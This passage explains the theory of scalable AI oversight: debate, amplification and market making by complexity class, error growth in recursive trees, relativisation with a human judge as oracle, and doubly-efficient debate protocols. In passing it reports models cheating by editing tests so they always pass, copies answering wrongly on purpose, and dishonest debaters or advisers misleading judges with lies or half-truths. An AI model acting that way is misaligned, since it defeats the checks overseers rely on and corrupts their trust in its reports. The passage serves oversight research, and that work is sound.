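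Debate also reaches PSPACE, which Irving and colleagues explain by the class's two equivalent definitions, as games of polynomial length and as recursion of polynomial depth. Short debates can still do more than shallow amplification trees. Alice and Bob needed two statements to find the best of a million holiday destinations, but a person who can only compare pairs would have to halve the list repeatedly, which takes a tree of about 20 levels. In debate, Bob can pick the one relevant rival, whereas in amplification a person has to think of the right subquestion. Irving and colleagues suggest closing this gap by training a model to ask subquestions that expose inconsistencies in the answers, which would add an opponent, as in debate.

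### Asking for one cell at a time

In 2020, Hubinger sorted alignment proposals by complexity class. He first placed amplification in PSPACE, but later that year he proved that it reaches EXP.

A computation that runs for exponential time may fill an exponential amount of memory, so nobody in the tree could write down its full state. Hubinger solves this by asking about one small piece of the memory at one moment. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a long tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, moving at most one cell per step. To work out what is in cell 7 at step 1,000, a person needs to know only what was in cells 6, 7 and 8 at step 999, whether the head was on one of them, and the machine's internal state. The person can ask three short questions about step 999 and apply the machine's rule to the answers. The people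 who receive those questions ask about step 998, and so on back to step 0, when the tape holds only the input. If the machine returns to its first cell before stopping, the person at the top can learn the result by asking about that cell at the final step.

The questions stay short even for enormous computations, because a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only about 1,000 bits to write. But the tree has as many levels as the computation has steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, it has 3¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁷, people at the bottom, though they ask only about a million different questions. Amplification avoids much of this repetition, since a model that has learned the answers for step 999 can supply them for questions about step 1,000. However, no training run could get through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

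Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a similar theorem about language models that call themselves. If a model can hold *S* symbols of text at once, where *S* is at least the length of the input, and its calls can nest to any depth, it can solve any problem that takes time exponential in *S*. In their construction, too, each call receives a step number and a tape position. If calls can nest only one level deep, the model can solve only problems that need about *S* symbols of memory, the same ones a single model can solve by periodically summarising its notes.

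EXP is also the upper limit for HCH if its questions stay within a fixed polynomial length and no question depends, directly or indirectly, on its own answer. There are only exponentially many such questions, so a program could compute all the answers in exponential time. The difference between PSPACE and EXP therefore comes from the depth of the tree. A longer debate would gain power in the same way, just as chess becomes harder to solve when the number of moves is unlimited. Hubinger's result does not show that cooperation between copies is inherently more powerful than opposition between debaters.

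### Market making and the classification of proposals

Hubinger also proposed market making, in which one model predicts what a person will eventually answer and a second model offers arguments that shift this prediction as far as possible. After several rounds, the person reads the arguments and answers, and the developers train the first model to predict that answer. After training, they use only the first model. It acts like a prediction market, and a prediction that no argument can shift should reflect what the person would believe after hearing every argument.

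Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the person can add only two numbers at a time. The second model may argue that the total is 155 because the first model predicts 70 for one half of the list and 85 for the other. If those predictions are right and the first model has predicted anything but 155 for the whole list, this argument will change that prediction. The same reasoning applies to each half, and so on down to single numbers, which the person can read directly, so only the true sums are stable predictions. Replacing the sums with questions about tape cells extends market making to problems in EXP.

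The argument depends on the person accepting predictions that nobody has checked. A critic pointed out that without this trust the person must verify everything in the transcript, which would limit the scheme to NP. Market making can also get stuck in circles like the one about 12 − 7. In a debate, the opponent can at least point out a circle if it is short enough to appear in the transcript.

Another difficulty is that an adviser can be rewarded for telling half-truths. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give the example of a person who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise the estimate to 40%, and a second would bring it back down to 20%. An adviser rewarded for each immediate gain in the person's apparent accuracy gets log 4 for revealing only the first fact and log 2 for revealing both, so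 the reward for misleading the person is twice as large. In market making, a later argument can supply the missing fact, but only if training continues until somebody has a reason to mention it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a mechanism that extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts, which they describe as still imperfect.

Hubinger's revised classification gives the following lower bounds, assuming a polynomial-time person and optimal models.

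| Proposal | Class reached |
|---|---|
| Training a model to imitate an unaided person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification with plain text | EXP |
| Market making with plain text | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R |

Two relatives of amplification, in which the assisted person scores the model's answers instead of writing them, also reach EXP. A pointer refers to a text that may be too long to read, and the person can open that text at any place. With pointers, people in the tree can hand each other a tape of any length and change one cell of it, so they can simulate any computation that eventually stops. Amplification can then reach R, the class of all problems that some program can decide with no limit on time or memory, but only if no model can tamper with the long texts.

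### How errors grow

These results assume that everyone in the tree answers correctly. A conclusion that needs 100 correct leaves (the questions at the bottom of the tree) holds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if each leaf is wrong 1% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. With 1,000 leaves the probability is 0.004%. A conclusion that needs a million correct leaves would hold 95% of the time only if the error rate were about one in 20 million.

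The number of leaves that must be right depends on the question and its answer. An assistant that misjudges 1% of the two million pairs of clauses in the lawyer's contract makes about 20,000 mistakes. If the contract has no conflicts, the tree will almost certainly report one anyway. If it has several, finding one is enough to justify the right verdict.

Debate avoids the problem only if Bob cannot predict the lawyer's mistakes. She judges only the pair he names, so her verdict would then be wrong about 1% of the time. But if he knows which 20,000 pairs she would misjudge, he can name one of them and win. Following a single path saves much work, but it protects against the judge's errors only to the extent that the debaters cannot exploit them. Debate also requires a debater who can find the flaw, and in an obfuscated argument neither side can feasibly do so. Amplification doesn't require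 anyone to look for flaws, but it also gives no one a reason to expose a copy that answers wrongly on purpose. Hubinger's overview therefore has the person and an earlier copy of the model inspect it regularly.

Repetition can control independent errors cheaply. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sampled answers to each step until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If each sample is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with one another, the vote goes wrong with probability

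1 / (1 + (*p* / (1 − *p*))ᵏ)

For *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, that is about one in a million, which raises the chance of getting all 100 leaves right from 37% to 99.99%. A lead of four votes would give a 99% chance of getting a million leaves right. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and the small model GPT-4.1 mini made all of them correctly with *k* = 3. They told the model the overall strategy and asked it for one move at a time, so the experiment tested how well a model carries out a decomposition provided by people.

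Voting cannot correct a mistake that most samples share. One of the million moves needed 18 rounds of votes, and the researchers had to discard overlong or badly formatted responses to reduce shared errors. In amplification, the helpers are copies of one model, so if the model misunderstands what makes a clause unfair, they probably all will.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. In another task, the model received a rule for shuffling up to 64 objects and had to say where a given object ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find the position after 40 shuffles, the helper asks where the object is after 20, then where an object starting from that position would be after another 20. A model that has mastered 20 shuffles can therefore help produce training data for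 40.

A short program split the questions in the person's place. The researchers trained a second model to imitate this program so that they could call the program less often. Each training run needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations from the program, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Models trained with amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as those trained with supervised learning, using about twice the computation per question.

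Accuracy fell slightly with each level of recursion, because the model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it was imitating, and that system was a little less accurate at each new level than the model had been one level below. The effect remained small, but the experiment left out one source of error, since the program always received the true answer when it asked for a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle sends an object. The results show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers without training becoming unstable. Christiano and colleagues state that the results provide no evidence on whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

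### Recursive decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Language models can now split up tasks themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model write code to search a long text and call itself on parts of it. Their system handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model could otherwise read, and a small model they trained to work this way improved on the original by a median of 28%.

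Later tests found that splitting a task can also lower a model's score. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, ran the same system on questions that require combining information from a whole document. One level of recursion raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0% to 42.1%, but a second level lowered it to 33.7%. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60% with one level and 55% with two. Each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, and DeepSeek's initial zero is partly due to answers in the wrong format. In *DAR* (2026), a paper on applying rules to cases, GPT-5.1's accuracy on questions about an airline's rules fell from 86.3% to 12.5% when it had to work recursively, but barely changed on yes-or-no legal questions.

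In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to delegate, which neither of these studies did. They rewarded each copy of the model for solving the subtask it received, in a game where making one item requires first making others. After training on items that take four to six stages, the model could also make items that take seven to nine, delegating up to ten levels deep.

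In that game a program can check every subtask. For subtasks in long documents, Gandhi and colleagues used another model as judge. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model write weighted success criteria for each subtask before handing it over, and then score the result. This helped little until they trained the model to write criteria that ranked verified successes above verified failures. The trained system beat earlier recursive agents by 5.38 and 13.14 points on two benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues chose not to train the criteria on the final reward because the same model writes the criteria and does the work, so its scores could rise without the work improving.

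Christiano and colleagues designed amplification for tasks that have no such outside check, where the only standard is how a person combines the answers to subtasks. The recent experiments show that models can learn to delegate well when an outside check exists, but they do not test whether a person's decompositions can supply the standard instead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes which tasks can usefully be split as an open question, since a subtask may lose context it needs.

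### Limits that nobody can build

A reader of Hubinger's classification objected that its theorems describe machines nobody can build. A perfectly trained HCH or debate system would solve problems outside P, which the reader argued no real machine can do. The reader concluded that no trained system will match the ideal, so the existing safety arguments, which are about the ideal, don't establish that any real system is safe.

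Taken literally, the first premise is wrong, because complexity classes concern inputs of unlimited size and a laptop can solve small instances of problems outside P. But the objection needs only the weaker premise that no trained model will answer every question optimally, which is hard to dispute. A model that is right on average may still be wrong on the rare questions that a deep tree depends on, and the theorems don't cover that case.

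Hubinger accepted that arguments about ideal models do not automatically carry over to real ones, and said that proposals would need guarantees that hold for real models too. He defended the complexity classes as analogies for comparing the theoretical power of proposals. This defence is reasonable for the broad distinctions. If a scheme could reach only P even with perfect models, better training would not take it beyond P, and developers would have reason to look for another scheme.

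The finer rankings are less informative. Amplification moved from PSPACE to EXP because Hubinger found a better strategy for the person, although the proposal did not change. The strategies are also artificial. Another participant in the discussion found the proof for debate more convincing than those for amplification and market making, because real debaters might well narrow a disagreement to a single point, but nobody expects a person to choose a transit system by asking about the contents of one cell on a Turing machine's tape.

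## Why the human judge is modelled as a black box

Interactive proofs with a single untrusted prover already cover all of PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. But the proof requires the judge to know exactly how each step of the decision works, and nobody knows that about a person's judgement. Debate therefore keeps a second debater, Bob, even though he seems to add work and weaken the guarantee, since debate reaches PSPACE only if one debater exposes the other's lies.

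In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow recounts how the theorem surprised the field. In 1986, he and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some claims that no solution exists have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. In 1989, Fortnow, Lund, Karloff and Nisan disproved the conjecture, and Shamir then extended their method to all of PSPACE. The 1986 result still holds, so the new method cannot work relative to every oracle.

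### Checking a count at a random point

Suppose a contract has two optional clauses, a penalty for late delivery and a right to cancel. The buyer's written policy accepts any draft that contains at least one of them. Let *x* be 1 if the draft contains the penalty clause and 0 otherwise, and define *y* the same way for the right to cancel. The policy is then *x* ∨ *y*, and a prover tries to convince the judge that the policy accepts three of the four possible drafts.

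The method starts by turning logic into arithmetic. "Not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*, "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*, and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. The policy becomes

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

which equals 1 for an acceptable draft and 0 for the other, so adding it up over the four drafts gives 3. But *P* also has a value when *x* is 37 and *y* is 5, although no such draft exists. To keep the numbers small, the judge and prover divide every result by 101 and keep only the remainder. The numbers from 0 to 100 form a finite field under this arithmetic, which means that the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing all hold.

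1. The prover claims a total of 3 and sends the sum over *y* with *x* left open: *g*(*x*) = *P*(*x*, 0) + *P*(*x*, 1) = *x* + 1.
2. The judge checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. She then draws a random value for *x*, say 37. Since *g*(37) = 38, the prover must now show that *P*(37, 0) + *P*(37, 1) = 38.
3. The prover sends *h*(*y*) = *P*(37, *y*) = 37 − 36*y*. The judge checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 37 + 1 = 38 and draws a random value for *y*, say 5.
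4. The judge works out *h*(5) from the prover's formula and *P*(37, 5) from the policy. Both are −143, which leaves 59 in the field, so she accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that all four drafts are acceptable. The true *g* would fail the first check, because 1 + 2 is not 4, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 3. But the lines *x* + 1 and 2*x* + 1 meet only at *x* = 0. Unless the judge draws 0, the prover has to defend another false claim, for example that the total at *x* = 37 is 75 when it is 38. The same thing happens with *y*, and the judge exposes the last false claim by computing *P* herself. The prover's chance of escaping detection is about 2%, and the judge can make it as small as she likes by using a larger field.

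The judge could look at all four drafts when there were only two optional clauses, but 100 optional clauses give more than 10³⁰ drafts. The protocol still takes only 100 rounds, and the judge still evaluates the policy at a single point. More complicated policies give polynomials of higher degree, and these need a larger field because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at up to *d* points. To reach PSPACE, Shamir also had to handle formulas that alternate between "there exists" and "for all". Translating each quantifier into arithmetic can double the degree, so his proof needs an extra step to keep it low.

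### Questions that nobody could answer

Suppose a lawyer's opinion of whether each draft is fair replaces the written policy, and *H*(*x*, *y*) is her answer. If she rejects only the draft with neither clause, her four answers match the policy exactly. The protocol runs as before until the last step, where the judge needs the value of *H* at *x* = 37 and *y* = 5. The lawyer can't supply it, because she can only give her opinion of a draft with or without a penalty clause, and *x* = 37 describes neither.

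The missing value does exist in a mathematical sense. There is only one polynomial that matches the lawyer's four answers and has degree at most one in each variable. In the field, its value at (37, 5) is

43 *H*(0, 0) + 22 *H*(0, 1) + 54 *H*(1, 0) + 84 *H*(1, 1)

With the lawyer's answers this comes to 160, which leaves a remainder of 59, as before. If she also accepted the draft with neither clause, it would come to 203, which leaves a remainder of 1. The judge needs all four answers to compute the value, and with 100 clauses she would need more than 10³⁰ answers. She cannot rely on the prover for the value, because she cannot check what it tells her. The lawyer might guess an answer for *x* = 37, but her guesses need not fit a single polynomial.

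This is the only obstacle. Fortnow proved that IP = PSPACE holds again if the oracle also answers questions at field points consistently. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "algebrises" for this, meaning that the theorem holds when the proof system also has access to a low-degree polynomial that matches the oracle on every genuine question.

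The PCP theorem has a similar limitation. It says that a prover can encode any short proof so that a judge who reads three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing an error. But Fortnow constructed an oracle relative to which, for any fixed k, reading n^k bits is not enough for some problem in NP, where n is the input's length.

Many AI tasks mix the two kinds of step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan is to collect the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and fit a statistical model to the rest. The judge could test the statistics at field points, but only an expert can say whether a flaw is clear. An oracle can also stand for other outside sources. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* includes search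 results and camera readings, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) adds laboratory tests on candidate drugs.

### What one prover cannot prove

A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and it fails for almost all oracles. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, then with probability 1 some problem in PSPACE has no interactive proof.

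The problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the questions of a given length. Suppose a contract has 30 optional clauses, which makes 1,073,741,824 possible drafts, and a coin toss has settled whether a lawyer judges each one fair or unfair. A program with little memory can find out whether the number judged fair is odd by asking about each draft in turn and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

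A judge with only one prover can't do the same. Suppose the count is odd, and an honest prover gets her to accept this with probability above 2/3, as the definition of an interactive proof requires. If the lawyer's verdict on one draft is then changed, the count becomes even. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did, and the judge can notice the difference only if she asks about that draft. If she asks 1,000 questions, the average draft has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. For almost any choice of the changed draft, she will therefore accept the false claim with probability close to 2/3 or higher, when the definition allows at most 1/3.

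A second result in the paper matters more for oversight because it concerns claims that something is absent, such as "this contract contains no conflicting clauses". Suppose there are about a million drafts and the lawyer has 20 yes-or-no questions about each, again with random answers. If one draft passes all 20, a prover can name it and the judge can check it with 20 questions. But Chang and colleagues proved that when the numbers grow in this way, the claim that no draft passes has no interactive proof.

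These theorems assume a prover with unlimited computing power. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that, for computations that query a random oracle, a judge cannot check the result with much less work than the computation itself, even if the judge only has to resist realistic provers.

A lawyer's opinions are not random, since her view of one draft is good evidence of her view of a similar one. Fortnow argues that a result about random oracles supports no conclusion beyond the existence of at least one oracle with the property in question. Chang and colleagues make a related point in the title of their paper. According to the random oracle hypothesis, relationships between complexity classes that hold for almost every oracle also hold without one, but IP and PSPACE are a striking counterexample. For oversight, the separation means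 that no one-prover protocol can be guaranteed to work for every possible judge. A protocol that used some regularity in human judgement might still work, but its designer would have to identify the regularity and show that people have it. Recent single-prover protocols take this route by restricting the oracle or the way the computation uses it.

### What the second debater replaces

Debate settles the question about the 30 clauses by halving, as it did with the count of primes. Alice splits the drafts by whether they contain the first clause and says whether the count in each half is odd or even. Bob picks a half where she is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half with the next clause. After 30 rounds only one draft is left, and the judge asks the lawyer about it.

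Chang and colleagues found that a single prover can play a similar game if the judge tosses a coin to choose each half. They showed that the resulting class equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, but its definition is very lenient because the judge need only accept true claims more than half the time and false ones less than half, however small the difference. In the example, a prover who keeps the lie about as small as possible loses with probability 1/2³⁰, so the judge would have to repeat the game about a billion times to have a good chance of catching the lie. Bob knows where the error is, so he chooses the correct half each time and catches the lie in one game.

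The general proof that debate reaches PSPACE also still holds. When Alice and Bob have set all the variables of a quantified formula, the judge can ask the lawyer about the resulting draft instead of checking brackets. The meaning of the quantifiers links a true formula to a win for Alice, so it doesn't matter how the lawyer reaches her opinion. Each variable is 0 or 1, so the judge always asks about a real draft.

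Fortnow notes that such formulas still capture all of PSPACE when they contain questions to an oracle, and that translating a problem into one requires no access to the oracle. He also warns that such results depend on how a machine may consult its oracle. A program with limited memory could write out an exponentially long question one symbol at a time, and debate would then no longer match PSPACE. Limiting questions to polynomial length prevents this, and it excludes no question that a human judge could read.

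NEXP follows the same pattern. Without an oracle, a judge can decide every problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate during the questioning, even if they lie and have agreed on a story beforehand. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved this theorem, MIP = NEXP, using polynomials over finite fields, and Chang and colleagues state that it too fails for almost every oracle. Cross-examination still works when an oracle is added. If the telephone company's program had to consult an engineer about whether two radio masts interfere, Bob would still name one pair and the judge would ask the engineer about that pair.

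| Class | When the judge can inspect every step | When some steps are a black box |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate | Two competing provers with cross-examination |

Polynomials explain the difference between the columns. In the example with two clauses, a false total forced the prover to send a line that was wrong at 100 of the 101 points, so testing one at random was almost certain to find the error. When the judge can ask only about real drafts, a false claim may depend on a single verdict among a billion, which somebody has to point out.

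A result that uses competing provers can still fail to relativise. In 1997 Feige and Kilian used two competing provers to decide problems in PSPACE in fewer rounds than ordinary interactive proofs need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that they relied on algebraic techniques that do not relativise, so their proof does not carry over to a debate with a human judge.

### The relativisation heuristic

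Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) report in *How to Avoid Debate* that the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute has turned this argument into a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Here the oracle describes the judge, which reverses the usual role of oracles in complexity theory. Since the 1970s, theorists have used them mainly to learn which proof techniques cannot settle a question such as P versus NP.

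The team presents the rule as a heuristic and has not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. It would welcome an application that broke the rule, because techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. It regards relativisation as necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that everyone can consult represents human intuition and its limits, but leaves out the limits of machine intuition. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore adds a second oracle for what a model can judge but a person cannot. A model may have learned shortcuts that answer a question quickly, although the same answer in steps a person could follow might be as long as the model's training data.

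Relativising theorems also let the provers consult the oracle, which represents the human judge, but a model in a debate cannot ask her about every draft. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* interprets these queries as the model's own predictions of what a person would say. The theorems therefore require debaters to know the judge's opinions well, but they need not know how she forms them.

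The heuristic does not apply where a program can check the whole task. Chen and colleagues describe self-proving models, introduced by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which learn to give an answer together with an interactive proof that it is correct. This works for problems that already have such proofs, and one prover is enough. Li and colleagues list numerical answers, formal mathematical proofs and automated tests of code as tasks that programs can check during training. They add that models often cheat when the training environment is slightly misconfigured, for instance by editing tests so that they always pass. Even when a program can confirm that code passes its tests, people still have to decide whether those are the right tests.

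Developers could try to apply the stronger theorems to human judgement by replacing the lawyer with a neural network trained to predict her verdicts, like the predictor that Irving and colleagues suggested. Anyone with the network's weights can inspect the calculations that produce its verdicts, and Chiesa and colleagues cite cryptographic proofs that networks as large as language models have computed their outputs correctly. A single prover could then prove what follows from a million of the predictor's verdicts. But the proof would not show whether the lawyer agrees with the predictor, and a dishonest prover would have an incentive to look for cases where she does not. To apply the theorems to the lawyer herself, somebody would have to "read the code" of her judgement, as Li and colleagues put it. They consider this implausible, though they leave open whether a weaker assumption about human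 judgement could lead to better protocols.

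## Doubly-efficient debate with provers of limited computing power

To dispute Alice's count of the primes below 2³⁰⁰, Bob needed more than 10⁴⁵ steps of computation, which no AI model could carry out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that if provers are assumed to have unlimited computing power, a protocol could require an honest model to try every possible solution in order to win. A theorem that makes this assumption also can't show whether lying takes less computation than refuting lies. If both debaters have limits, a false argument might take minutes to produce and centuries to refute.

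Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras look for protocols in which the honest side does little more work than it takes to solve the problem. They also count the questions put to people.

### What the definition requires

Their definition describes a debate protocol by three quantities: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of oracle queries the judge makes, where each query is one human judgement. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". The protocol decides a problem if it meets two conditions, for some *c* above 1/2 and some *s* below it:

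- When the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- When the true answer is "no" and Bob is honest, Alice wins with probability at most *s*, whatever she does.

The time limit applies only to the honest side, so the dishonest side must lose more often than it wins even with unlimited computing time. This formalizes the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying. A protocol is "doubly-efficient" if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than they do, ideally with a number of human judgements that does not grow with the size of the problem.

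The definition also implies that if the true answer is "yes" and Alice is able to play the honest strategy, she wins with probability at least *c* in any equilibrium. Otherwise she would gain by switching to the honest strategy. In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob had no such strategy to switch to, because he could not find the factors.

Because the debaters rely on their own predictions of human opinion, the amount of human work in a training debate depends only on the number of judge queries, not on how long the debaters compute. After training, the models still debate, but no person takes part, and the developers trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

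### Halving a computation that the debaters can run

The first protocol applies the halving game from the original proposal to a computation short enough for the debaters to run. The computation takes *T* steps and uses *S* bits of memory. Alice reports the memory's contents at each midpoint, and the judge checks the single step that remains at the end, asking a person if that step calls for human judgement.

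Up to constant factors, each honest debater needs *T* log *T* time and the judge needs *S* log *T* time. The judge asks for at most one human judgement. Alice runs the computation only once, and Bob does at most about twice as much work. The log *T* factor in the debaters' time comes from tracking a position in memory, which takes about log *T* bits.

The judge may still need too much time if the computation uses a lot of memory. For example, a literature review might take a million steps and have 50,000 words of working notes. Halving the disputed steps until one is left takes about 20 rounds, so the judge receives 20 versions of the notes, or a million words, to settle a dispute that may concern one study.

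The second protocol uses cross-examination to avoid this. As in the circuit debate, Alice writes out the whole transcript, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. The debaters' time is the same as before, but the judge's time no longer depends on the memory and falls to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle. In the review, the judge would read the one study in dispute.

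For the lawyer's contract, Alice records a verdict on each of the 1,999,000 pairs of clauses and Bob names a pair she got wrong. The lawyer looks at two clauses for a minute instead of working for 17 years. Both debaters have to assess every pair, which is acceptable if they are fast machines. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give a similar example, in which developers train a model on feedback about a whole contract but show raters only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

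### When people disagree

Both protocols assume that each question of judgement has one fixed answer, but lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model a human judgement as the opinion of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of being answered "yes".

Their example is the review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws and keeps only randomised controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. People disagree about which flaws are clear, so two runs of the same plan may include different studies and reach different conclusions. Under the theorem, the right answer is "yes" if the probability that the plan concludes caffeine helps is above 2/3, and "no" if it is below 1/3. There is no guarantee for probabilities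 in between.

A written transcript is no longer enough, because Alice could record whichever opinions suit her and say that the people drawn happened to hold them. The same problem arose in the planetary simulation, where a dishonest Alice could choose the random noise. The new protocol has the debaters generate the randomness together, one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that a random person would answer "yes". Say she puts it at 3/4 for the question of whether a particular study has a clear flaw.
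2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. Separate copies of the models supply the numbers, so neither side can see the other's first. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.85 give 0.47.
3. If the result is at most 3/4, the transcript records "flawed" and Alice leaves the study out. Otherwise she keeps it.
4. Bob either lets the debate go on to the next step or aborts because he thinks 3/4 is wrong.
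5. If he aborts, the judge puts the question to *r* randomly chosen people and compares the share who say "flawed" with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the two differ by 1/(4*d*) or more, where *d* is a number that sets the precision. Otherwise she wins.
6. If Bob never aborts, the judge accepts the answer at the end of the transcript.

One honest debater is enough to make the draw fair. If Bob's number is uniformly random and Alice has to choose hers without seeing it, the combined number is also uniformly random. So Alice can lie about the probabilities but cannot choose the draws. Bob can see the draws before he decides whether to abort, but this helps him little, because the judge will side with Alice more than 98% of the time if her figure is accurate.

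### The K-Lipschitz condition

A dishonest Alice may still shade every probability slightly in her favour, so that no single figure is far enough out for a sample of people to expose it. Whether such small lies add up depends on the plan. A plan is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of people's answers by at most δ changes the probability of its final "yes" by less than *K*δ. In symbols, with *M* for the plan, *x* for its input, *O* for people's actual opinions and *O*′ for any other set of opinions,

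|P[*M* says "yes" to *x* under *O*] − P[*M* says "yes" to *x* under *O*′]| < *K* · max |P[*O*(*z*) = 1] − P[*O*′(*z*) = 1]|

where the maximum is over all questions *z*. If Alice misstates every probability by less than 1/*d*, the debate runs as though people held the opinions she described, and the outcome shifts by less than *K*/*d*.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the condition by comparing an average with a parity. Suppose a survey has 100 questions, and everyone would answer "no" to all of them. If 1% of people change their minds on each question, the average share of "yes" answers rises by one percentage point, but the probability that the number of "yes" answers is odd rises from zero to 43%. The researchers argue that computing such a parity accurately has little point, because small errors in estimating people's opinions would spoil it even if people answered every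 question themselves.

In the caffeine review, *K* would be about 1 if the conclusion depended on the verdict on only one study. If the conclusion required people to pass all 30 studies, *K* could be close to 30, since a change of one percentage point in the probability of each verdict could change the probability of the outcome by 26 points.

This problem becomes serious for long documents. If a contract counts as sound only when nobody objects to any of its 1,999,000 pairs of clauses, *K* can be about two million. It would be better to ask 100 people about each pair and go by the majority. If people agree that no pairs conflict, *K* then drops below 4, because small changes of opinion almost never overturn a majority of 100. The debaters must predict a hundred times as many opinions, but the judge still has to settle only one disputed probability.

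The three protocols have the following costs, up to constant factors:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Written transcript with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Noisy answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

In conference slides, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras summarise the noisy result as needing a constant number of human judgements for any problem a probabilistic algorithm can solve. This is true only if *K* stays fixed as problems grow. Every plan of *T* steps satisfies the condition for some *K* proportional to *T*, but according to the paper, the protocol saves effort only when *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. Even a simple majority vote can fail to meet this requirement. If people split evenly on each of *n* questions, a plan that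 follows the majority of the *n* answers has a *K* of about 0.8√*n*. If 60% of people would say "yes" to each question, *K* never exceeds about 10, however many questions there are.

### What "constant" comes to

The published protocol sets *d* = 150*K*, rounded up, and *r* = 192*d*² log 100, using the natural logarithm. For *K* = 1,

*r* = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

So when Bob aborts, the judge needs nearly 20 million people's opinions on whether one study has a clear flaw. At a minute each, that is about 166 years of full-time work, ten times what the lawyer would need to check every pair of clauses in her contract. For *K* = 10, the judge needs two billion opinions.

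The figure follows from the proof. Alice's estimate may be off by up to 1/(8*d*), and so may the judge's, which together account for the permitted gap of 1/(4*d*). The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard result about averages, by which the average of *N* answers misses the true probability by *t* or more with probability below 2*e*^(−*t*²*N*/3). With *t* = 1/(8*d*) and *N* = *r*, this comes to 2/100, the 2% chance of error that the proof allows the judge. (One line of the proof has 48 where this calculation gives 192, but the 2% is right.)

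Even then, the honest side is only guaranteed a 60% chance of winning. An honest Alice's chance starts at 2/3 or more, then falls by up to 1/150 because of small misstatements and by up to 2% for each of two sampling errors, which leaves about 63%. When the true answer is "no", the errors in Alice's favour add up to exactly 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome can raise reliability to 99%, but this takes about 130 debates, and Bob could abort in every one.

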